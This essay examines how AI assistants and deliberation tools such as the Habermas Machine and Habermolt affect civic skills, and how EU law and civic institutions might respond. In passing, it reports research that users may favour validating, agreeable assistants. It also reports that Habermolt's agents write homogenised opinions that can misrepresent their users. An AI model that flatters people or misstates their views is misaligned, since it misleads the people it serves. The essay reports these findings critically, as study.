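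Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't want people to rely on their assistants too much. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, the company tells Claude to encourage independent thinking and not to aim for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of software but doesn't want to learn programming. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, in which it asks its models to help people make their own decisions. In October 2025, it added a section asking them to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

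These principles mostly protect the user's own interests. A tenant who is happy to have an assistant always deal with the landlord would presumably, on reflection, endorse that reliance, so Claude would have no reason to mention the tenants' association, even if it badly needed members. OpenAI's section on ties comes closer to Tocqueville's concern, but someone absorbed in family and friends already has plenty of ties.

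Commercial pressure works against even these modest principles. A customer who asks for a letter and gets a question can switch to a rival that writes the letter. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that users may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive disagreement, so a company that aims to satisfy users may worsen deliberation.

The pressure is weaker when the buyer is not the user. A school wants its pupils to pass exams they will sit without an assistant, so it may insist on a learning mode that the pupils would switch off if they could. Hardly anyone buys an assistant on behalf of citizens, but the organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its tools, and its members have already agreed to spend weekends on it. Tools that make people think are therefore more likely to be used in assemblies than on people's phones.

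### Helping people deliberate with one another

The best-known tool for groups is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people with opposing views find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A small group considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

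1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model uses the paragraphs to draft a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
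6. The system drafts revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the members rank those. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The system can count the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If three drafts beat one another in a circle, the method ignores the narrowest of the three victories. A draft that two-fifths of the group love and the rest hate will lose to a compromise that the rest prefer. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

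The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Group members preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' statements, though by a fairly small margin. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were also less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

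These results concern the statements and people's opinions, and don't show whether taking part made members better at finding common ground without the machine. Members did get some practice, because they had to give reasons and respond to a statement that included other people's views. But the machine did the hardest part, which was finding words that opponents could accept. DemocracyNext objects that members never dealt directly with one another, and doubts that the process counts as deliberation.

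Other critics question whether groups should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. It also cites *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, in which Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Tenants who all endorsed a statement in favour of "fair rents", for example, might have learned more by finding out where they disagreed.

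Several newer projects leave the discussion to people and use AI to support it. In Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each member got a facilitator-checked summary in their own language. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes an assembly in Seoul, where fifty residents discussed climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions online. AI helped those citizens make their points clearly and sorted their opinions for the assembly.

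In Japan, a party called Team Mirai lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. The party won eleven lower-house seats in February 2026, and its lawmakers may take a proposal to parliament if enough people support it. Many of the party's bills are small, such as extending HPV vaccination to men, but a citizen who sees one pass has evidence that speaking up can work.

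Even modest help from AI can take away something useful. Organisers often want AI to sort a group's ideas into themes, because this takes people hours. One facilitator told DemocracyNext that the sorting "is the heart of the process", and others had noticed groups lose energy when AI took it over. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the finding that jurors who deliberated longest may have gained most from it.

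AI can also help political opponents talk to each other directly. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, ran a randomised trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an assistant that suggested messages, which they could accept, change or ignore. Partners of those with the assistant reported better conversations, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. These results don't show whether the person with the assistant would write a more considerate message without it next time, which matters more for civic capacity.

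### Who would come to a meeting run by AI?

Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to allow structured dialogue among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, but he thinks democratic institutions cannot yet govern it. AI could also discourage people from taking part.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising arguments or dealing with disruption. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, they asked people how interested they would be in taking part.

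People were 0.30 points less willing to join the deliberation when AI did the task. This is a small effect, since the average answer was 3.95 with a standard deviation of 1.98. People also expected the deliberation to be worse. They particularly disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, which is what most of these tools do, but hardly minded it checking facts.

People who saw large benefits in AI, or few risks, showed little or no reluctance, so most of the average drop came from everyone else. An AI-run assembly might therefore attract too many AI enthusiasts, which would be a particular problem if its subject was AI. This would add to an existing imbalance, because people interested in politics were more willing to take part whoever ran the meeting.

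The survey asked about hypothetical meetings, and people who used the Habermas Machine tended to like its work. Attitudes may also have changed since early 2025. But most people invited to an assembly have never tried such a tool, so their first reaction matters.

### Sending an agent instead

People who won't come to a meeting could send an AI agent. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for their users (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *Habermolt*).

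The agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in a text memory that the user can read and edit. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf and can read everyone else's. The agents don't bargain with one another directly. An agent can propose a group statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Every agent then ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

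A deliberation has no fixed end. When a new proposal arrives, the system places it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. Users can change their agent's memory, opinions, rankings or proposals at any time, and the system then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

The interview already gives the agent some power over its user's views. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. The same parent will lean towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

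The agents also tended to write similar opinions. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745 to others on the same question, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about that question. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Giving agents more information about their users did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, presumably with unusually interested users, but the pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their knowledge with the underlying model's default answers.

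Users could have corrected this, but of the 91 whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and Duys think people won't bother to check unless the outcome matters to them. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it says in future. Its earlier opinions remain until the user finds and changes each one, which takes more work if the agent has been very active.

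An experiment in a Stanford class gives some idea of how much checking agents may need. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account by the people who ran the class, describes how thirty students each trained an agent to vote for them on ten shareholder proposals. The students had already voted on the same proposals in a survey, without being told that it would be used to test the agents. The agents matched the students' votes 62% of the time, while guessing would have matched about half.

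Two agents got all ten right. One student had asked for the questions Claude expected her to find hardest, and the other had told it to argue with him. If every agent had been right 62% of the time, the chance of at least two perfect scores among thirty would be about 3%. So these two were probably better than average, but two cases are too few to show that the training was the reason.

The training may also have helped the students understand their own views. One learned from his agent's guesses that he wanted transparency without restrictions, a principle he had never put into words. But according to the account, Claude sometimes seemed to be thinking in the students' place. Teaching an agent can evidently help people examine their own views, at least if they argue back. Habermolt's users get some of this benefit from the interviews, but none from the deliberations that their agents join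 without them.

### Agents that serve democracy

Lazar and Cuéllar worry about agents that belong to large platforms, and would like to see agents that work for citizens. They suggest "cognitive prosthetics" that would help people act on their considered goals instead of passing urges, for instance by selecting news for them in place of a platform's algorithm. Other agents would act as "shields" against surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks. "Advocates" would assert people's rights, perhaps against a rich opponent who sues to silence critics.

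An agent could do all of this well and still leave its user as isolated as before. An advocate that works for an association would help more with Tocqueville's problem than the other proposals. It could consult a million members, follow decisions the staff have no time for, and find other groups to work with. This would make the association more useful to its members, whereas a personal advocate gives people one less reason to join.

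Lazar and Cuéllar would still keep some tasks for people. An agent that speaks for an excluded minority does not include its members, who should take part themselves. Citizens who let agents settle on a common agenda miss the discussions that might have made them think more about others' interests. People who lose a vote need to see how the decision was made, which is hard if it came from a system that few can understand. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, similarly want to keep language models well away from formal decisions, but think they could help people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

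Low and Duys accept that sending an agent may let people's civic skills decay. They reply that their aim is to represent people who would otherwise have no voice, not to replace those who already take part. This defence is fair in the case of a tenant who works nights and can't attend the committee that sets the rent. It is less convincing for tenants who could attend, because once they have an agent they may feel they have done their part.

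### Can AI form citizens?

The Cosmos Institute thinks no AI system can supply formation, the effect that taking part in civic life has on the people who do it. In its view, formation comes from being responsible for consequences alongside fellow citizens whose lives are bound up with one's own. A tool can explain a planning document to a resident or help her find like-minded neighbours, but this only makes it easier for her to start taking part.

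DemocracyNext is more hopeful. It divides civic capacity into seven "muscles", such as reasoning, dialogue and facilitation, and thinks well-designed AI could exercise most of them. But it concedes that AI may have no good use for one part of deliberation, the feeling of being accountable to the people one depends on. That feeling is close to what the Cosmos Institute means by formation. Both organizations also reject agents that take people's place. They disagree mainly about whether practicing a skill such as giving reasons with an AI tool makes someone better at it among other people.

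Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which people who took part in deliberation came away knowing more about policy. DemocracyNext cites others in which participants became more tolerant and more engaged in politics, with some lasting effects. This evidence is mainly about people deliberating with each other. AI might help spread such deliberation, but the evidence doesn't show that AI adds anything to it.

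Citizens' assemblies also raise a difficulty for the Cosmos Institute. Most assemblies only make recommendations, and officials take responsibility for the result. If the members still become better citizens, responsibility for consequences can't be the only thing that forms citizens. Comparing assemblies that have real power with ones that only advise would test this without any AI.

To test the tools, a town could let residents decide how to spend a neighbourhood fund. It would randomly offer some of them ordinary meetings, some meetings with AI support, and some an agent to take part for them. Six months later it would ask everyone to help settle a new dispute without AI. Assessors who didn't know which offer each person had received would judge whether they could explain the other side's reasons, suggest a workable compromise and keep a discussion going. The results might look like this,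 with invented numbers:

| What the town offers | Residents who accept, out of 1,000 | Average gain in skill for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings | 50 | 10 points | 500 |
| Meetings with AI support | 150 | 6 points | 900 |
| An agent | 600 | 0.5 points | 300 |

A study that tested only the participants would make ordinary meetings look best, and one that counted users would make agents look best. Only the total shows that meetings with AI support helped the town most, even though each person learned less. In practice, the assessors would also have to test people who turned the offer down, because those who accept are likely to be more capable to begin with.

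To settle the dispute over formation, the town would also have to randomly give the AI support to half of the residents who had already agreed to attend, because a tool might raise the total only by attracting more people. If that half did better six months later, the Cosmos Institute would be wrong to think that AI can only make it easier to begin. If both halves did equally well, its view would hold, and the tools would still be worth having wherever they brought more people in. If the half with AI did worse, organisers would have to weigh the extra attendance against what everyone who attended had failed to learn.

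## What can law and civic institutions do?

Tools that prompt people to think help only those who choose to use them, so preventing soft despotism probably takes more than good design. Republican theorists such as Pettit would use the law to limit what the powerful can do, and they want courts, elections and protests through which people can challenge them. In a lecture for the Cosmos Institute, McCord argues that these measures address a different danger, the one Montesquieu feared in the eighteenth century, when power gathered in one place and a constitution could divide it. Soft despotism, McCord argues, has no such centre, so "there's nothing for the separation of powers to separate". Tocqueville's answer was practice in self-government, and in McCord's view no statute can restore that habit to a people that has lost it.

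McCord is right that a court can't order anyone to give back a skill. But the law can give citizens decisions to make, as it did with the juries and townships that Tocqueville admired. A statute can leave disputes for people to settle, even if it can't make them good at it. AI's power is also less diffuse than McCord suggests. If a housing office uses AI to allocate flats, or a company decides what an assistant leaves out by default, there is an identifiable organization whose decisions can be checked.

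Checks also work better when people are practiced at using them. To take invented numbers, suppose a housing office that uses AI wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants a year, and each has a right to an explanation. If one in five asks for it, half of those can see what went wrong, and half of those appeal, the office will get 50 appeals and 950 mistakes will go unchallenged. An association that collected the explanations might notice that they all contained the same error and get the office to correct it for everyone.

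The two remedies can still conflict. A regulator that found and fixed all 1,000 mistakes by itself would help the applicants more than the association could, but it would leave the association with nothing to do. A republican could accept this as long as the public controlled the regulator, while a Tocquevillian would see it as one more guardian. Hardly anyone would leave families without homes so that their neighbours could get practice in acting together, so that practice has to come mainly from matters where mistakes do less harm.

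### Overseers and explanations

The European Union's AI Act puts its main checks on systems it classes as "high-risk". Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, policing or deciding who gets essential services. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14, which DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers should be able to interpret the output, intervene and stop the system. The stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that Article 86 covers decisions that rely on a high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health,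 safety or rights can ask whoever made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The table combines the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) with the earlier dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | New systems for hiring, education, essential services and the other listed uses | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
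| Human oversight | New systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Human oversight | Systems already in use by those dates | Only after a significant change of design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Explanation of a decision | Most of the listed uses | 2 August 2026, though people may not be able to use it yet |

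A council that installed a system for deciding benefits in November 2027 could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting the oversight rules. Article 86, on explanations, is not among the postponed parts of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

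Both rules address domination by making it harder for an office to use its power over people without answering for it. But an explanation is only the first step towards contesting a decision, and Article 86 does not itself give anyone a right to have the decision changed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An AlgoSoc essay predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. That older law mainly helps people when a machine has made the decision alone. Article 86 could add protection when an official signs off on an AI's recommendation, which is probably more common.

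The overseer is the weakest part of this safeguard. The Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (Article 14, Mishcon de Reya's copy). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people work. A clerk who has one minute for each case may know about automation bias and still approve whatever the system recommends.

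The law does a little for officials' skills, through two duties that don't cover the public. Offices must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, although this duty has been postponed to the same dates. The other duty used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations now only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

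These checks cost the public little directly, because most of the expense falls on developers and on the offices that use their systems. They apply across the EU to decisions about jobs, school places and benefits, but not to an assistant that writes a tenant's letters, which would not normally count as high-risk. However, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose maker also built the underlying model. The amended Act lets it inspect and fine these companies, including after a complaint from the public. This is the sort of control that Pettit wants over powerful companies, but the AI Office can only punish breaches of the Act, and an accurate, polite assistant does not breach the Act by leaving its users unable to manage without it.

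### Moving to another assistant

People can leave an assistant more easily if they can take their history with them. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them some help. It lets them get a copy of personal data they have provided to a company, in a format other software can read, and pass it to a rival. The right applies when the company processes the data on the basis of their consent or a contract with them.

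European regulators read "provided" to include records of what someone did on a service, but not the conclusions a company has drawn from them. A user could therefore probably take her old conversations to another assistant, but she might have to leave behind what she may miss most, the profile of how she likes her letters written and which relatives she avoids.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to let users move their data free of charge, with continuous access. The Act can cover virtual assistants, but these duties apply only to companies and services that the European Commission has designated. In the United States, the ACCESS Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, would make large platforms let users transfer their data and keep in touch with people on rival services. Its sponsors had social media in mind, but legislators could write a similar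 rule for assistants.

Rules that make it easier to switch assistants reduce domination but don't address lost capacity, because people who switch still depend on an assistant. The rules could also benefit users who stay, if the threat of losing customers makes companies behave better. Companies would have to pay for the engineering, and users would face some privacy risk, since a file containing ten years of someone's letters would attract thieves.

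Whether enough people would switch is uncertain. Mobile phone companies in many countries have to let customers keep their number, which works the same way on every network, but one assistant may be unable to make much use of what another has learned. Associations could help too, because a company would find it hard to ignore a union whose 10,000 members threatened to leave together.

### A weekend in Dallas

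America in One Room is the best-known attempt to measure whether organised discussion has lasting effects on citizens. In September 2019, its organisers brought 523 registered voters, recruited from a national random sample, to Dallas for a long weekend. The voters discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people only answered surveys. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) tracked both groups until after the presidential election of November 2020.

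People's policy views changed a good deal over the weekend, but ten months later they had mostly drifted back and no longer differed clearly from the control group's. Their engagement lasted better. Participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. That knowledge hadn't improved by the end of the weekend, so they apparently learned this afterwards by paying attention.

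The most striking result, and one that is harder to believe, is that a year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues show that survey dropout did not create this gap. But they also used the control group to predict each participant's vote from that person's characteristics before the weekend. The predictions were about right for most participants, except those whose views were near the middle or slightly to the left of it. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before anyone reached Dallas. They estimate that changes in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 points overall, and about 6 in that middle group.

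For civic capacity, it matters more whether people voted than whom they chose. In the middle group, participants were 6.4 points more likely than the control group to say they would vote, but the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger evidence that the weekend increased voting comes from a model that traces its effect through attention, confidence and knowledge. Each seemed to make people more likely to say they would vote. After the election, attention and knowledge still had an effect on whether people reported having voted, but confidence did not. Official voting records gave similar results.

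The model relies on the assumption that no omitted factor makes people both more attentive and more likely to vote, but a strong sense of duty could easily do both. Still, engagement seems to have increased most among people who started with the least political knowledge, which is encouraging because many civic projects mainly attract the people who need them least.

The participants also only gave opinions and had nothing to decide, so the study provides evidence about discussion but not about the effects of being responsible for the result. It didn't test whether they could chair a meeting or organise their neighbours either.

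Reaching many people this way would be very hard. Holding a weekend of this size every week of the year would involve only about 27,000 people, and each one would need flights, hotel rooms and trained moderators. Fishkin and colleagues hope to spread the benefits with an automated online platform, which had already handled up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. The platform would be far cheaper, but participants in Dallas spent a whole weekend with the same small group, and if getting to know one another helped change them, a video call may change people less.

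### Deciding how to spend money

Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend some public money. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began it in 1989, and many other cities have since copied it. In New York's version, a city council member sets aside at least $1 million for local building projects. Residents suggest ideas, volunteers spend months working with city staff to turn them into costed proposals, and then anyone in the district can vote, including teenagers and noncitizens. The winning projects tend to be small, such as school repairs and better street crossings. Tocqueville would not have objected to their size, since his own example of a lesson in public business was a single road.

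*Testing the Participation Hypothesis* (Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds, 2023) used voting records to compare New Yorkers who had taken part in participatory budgeting with similar people who had not. Participants became more likely to vote in ordinary elections. The effect was larger among groups that usually vote less, such as young people and people on low incomes.

Matching people on their records makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show why one of two similar neighbours turned up. Someone who has just had a child and started to care about the local school might join the budget vote and begin voting in elections for the same reason. Random invitations would give better evidence. So would comparing people who only ticked a ballot with the volunteers who worked on the proposals. If the benefit comes from practice, the volunteers should gain much more, and a city that wants capable citizens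 should create more places for volunteers instead of only trying to raise turnout.

Cities would spend most of the money on public works anyway, so the process mainly takes extra staff time and residents' evenings. Everyone in a district can take part, though usually only a small share do. AI could help more people take part by translating proposals and estimating costs, but it could also remove much of the practice residents get from doing so. If a city let AI write the proposals and choose a balanced list of projects, residents would still vote, but they would no longer spend months arguing over the projects first.

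Participatory budgeting is mainly a remedy for lost capacity. It gives people a little control over one part of a budget, but it does not restrain whoever sets the rest of it.

### Strangers or organised groups?

Farrell and Han object that enthusiasts for randomly selected assemblies neglect organised groups. In their view, democracy depends more on parties, unions and churches, which last for years and whose members have interests to defend. People in these groups learn to compromise because they will need one another again, and those who lose an argument stay because they may win the next one.

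One of their examples is ISAIAH, an organisation in Minnesota that brings together churches, Islamic centres, child-care centres, rural workers and students. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while much of its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The organisation could have split, but its leaders had already spent years meeting regularly to negotiate their differences, and they agreed to stay together. The next year they helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

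Another example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys across the United States. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over how it should work. Patients and donors' families forced their way in, and the groups argued for about a decade before they reached a compromise that most of them could accept. People were contesting a system that might decide whether they lived, and the practice made them a group that could act together.

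These cases support Farrell and Han's point that lasting groups can do things an assembly can't, but they don't show how often groups succeed. Much of the account of ISAIAH comes from its former director, and Farrell and Han accept that it is not typical. They also point out that associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Another weakness of organised groups, which random selection partly corrects, is that they speak for people who have already joined something. The least knowledgeable participants in Dallas might never have come to an ISAIAH meeting. An assembly would do more good if it introduced such people to groups they could join afterwards.

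Organising is slow and needs paid staff, and its reach depends on how many people want to join. Governments can help without running the groups themselves, by providing rooms, protecting the right to organise, and letting associations bring cases on behalf of many people. The EU already allows approved consumer organisations to bring collective cases over breaches of certain laws, and the amended AI Act brought forward the provision that adds the Act to that list. A collective case could combine thousands of separate complaints into one that a company has to take seriously. But a consumer organisation run by lawyers gives its supporters little practice in acting together. For Tocqueville's purposes, it would be better if the people affected collected the evidence and decided what settlement to accept.

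### The lowest level that can do the job

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest competent level. The residents of a street should settle what they can, and the city should step in only when they can't. The idea has a long history in Catholic social teaching. In *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 letter on industrial labour, Pope Leo XIII defended workers' associations and said that the state should protect them without interfering in how they ran themselves. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931. He called it unjust for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do, and said that the larger body should help its members and "never destroy and absorb them".

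Their successor Leo XIV has placed AI in the same tradition. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, and Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

Pius's distinction between helping and absorbing is a useful test for AI in public life. A city helps a residents' committee by giving it an AI assistant to explain the parks budget. If the city closes the committee because the city's AI can plan the parks better, it is absorbing the committee, even if the parks improve.

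The difficulty with subsidiarity is the word "competent". A central office with good data and AI may soon plan parks, buses and school places better than any committee. If competence means doing the job best, subsidiarity would then move nearly every decision upwards. Residents would get less practice and become less competent, which would justify moving the next decision too. EU law has a version of this problem, because its principle of subsidiarity allows the EU to act when member states can't achieve an aim well enough and the EU could do it better. To protect civic capacity, the principle has to leave a decision with people who can make it acceptably, with help if needed, even when someone else could make it somewhat better.

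Local control leads to some worse decisions. A committee may plant the wrong trees or forget the playground. Some towns will do much worse than others, and a local majority may use its power against a minority, as white majorities in the American South did for generations. Subsidiarity therefore needs the republicans' checks. Anyone a neighbourhood committee treats unfairly must be able to appeal to a court that the committee doesn't control.

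Subsidiarity could reach more people than assemblies can, because everyone lives in a local area and most areas have something to decide. But there is still little evidence that making local decisions makes people more capable. A country could test this by giving the same small powers and budget to neighbourhood committees in randomly chosen towns five years before the rest. Researchers could then give residents of both groups of towns an unfamiliar local problem and compare how well they solve it together.
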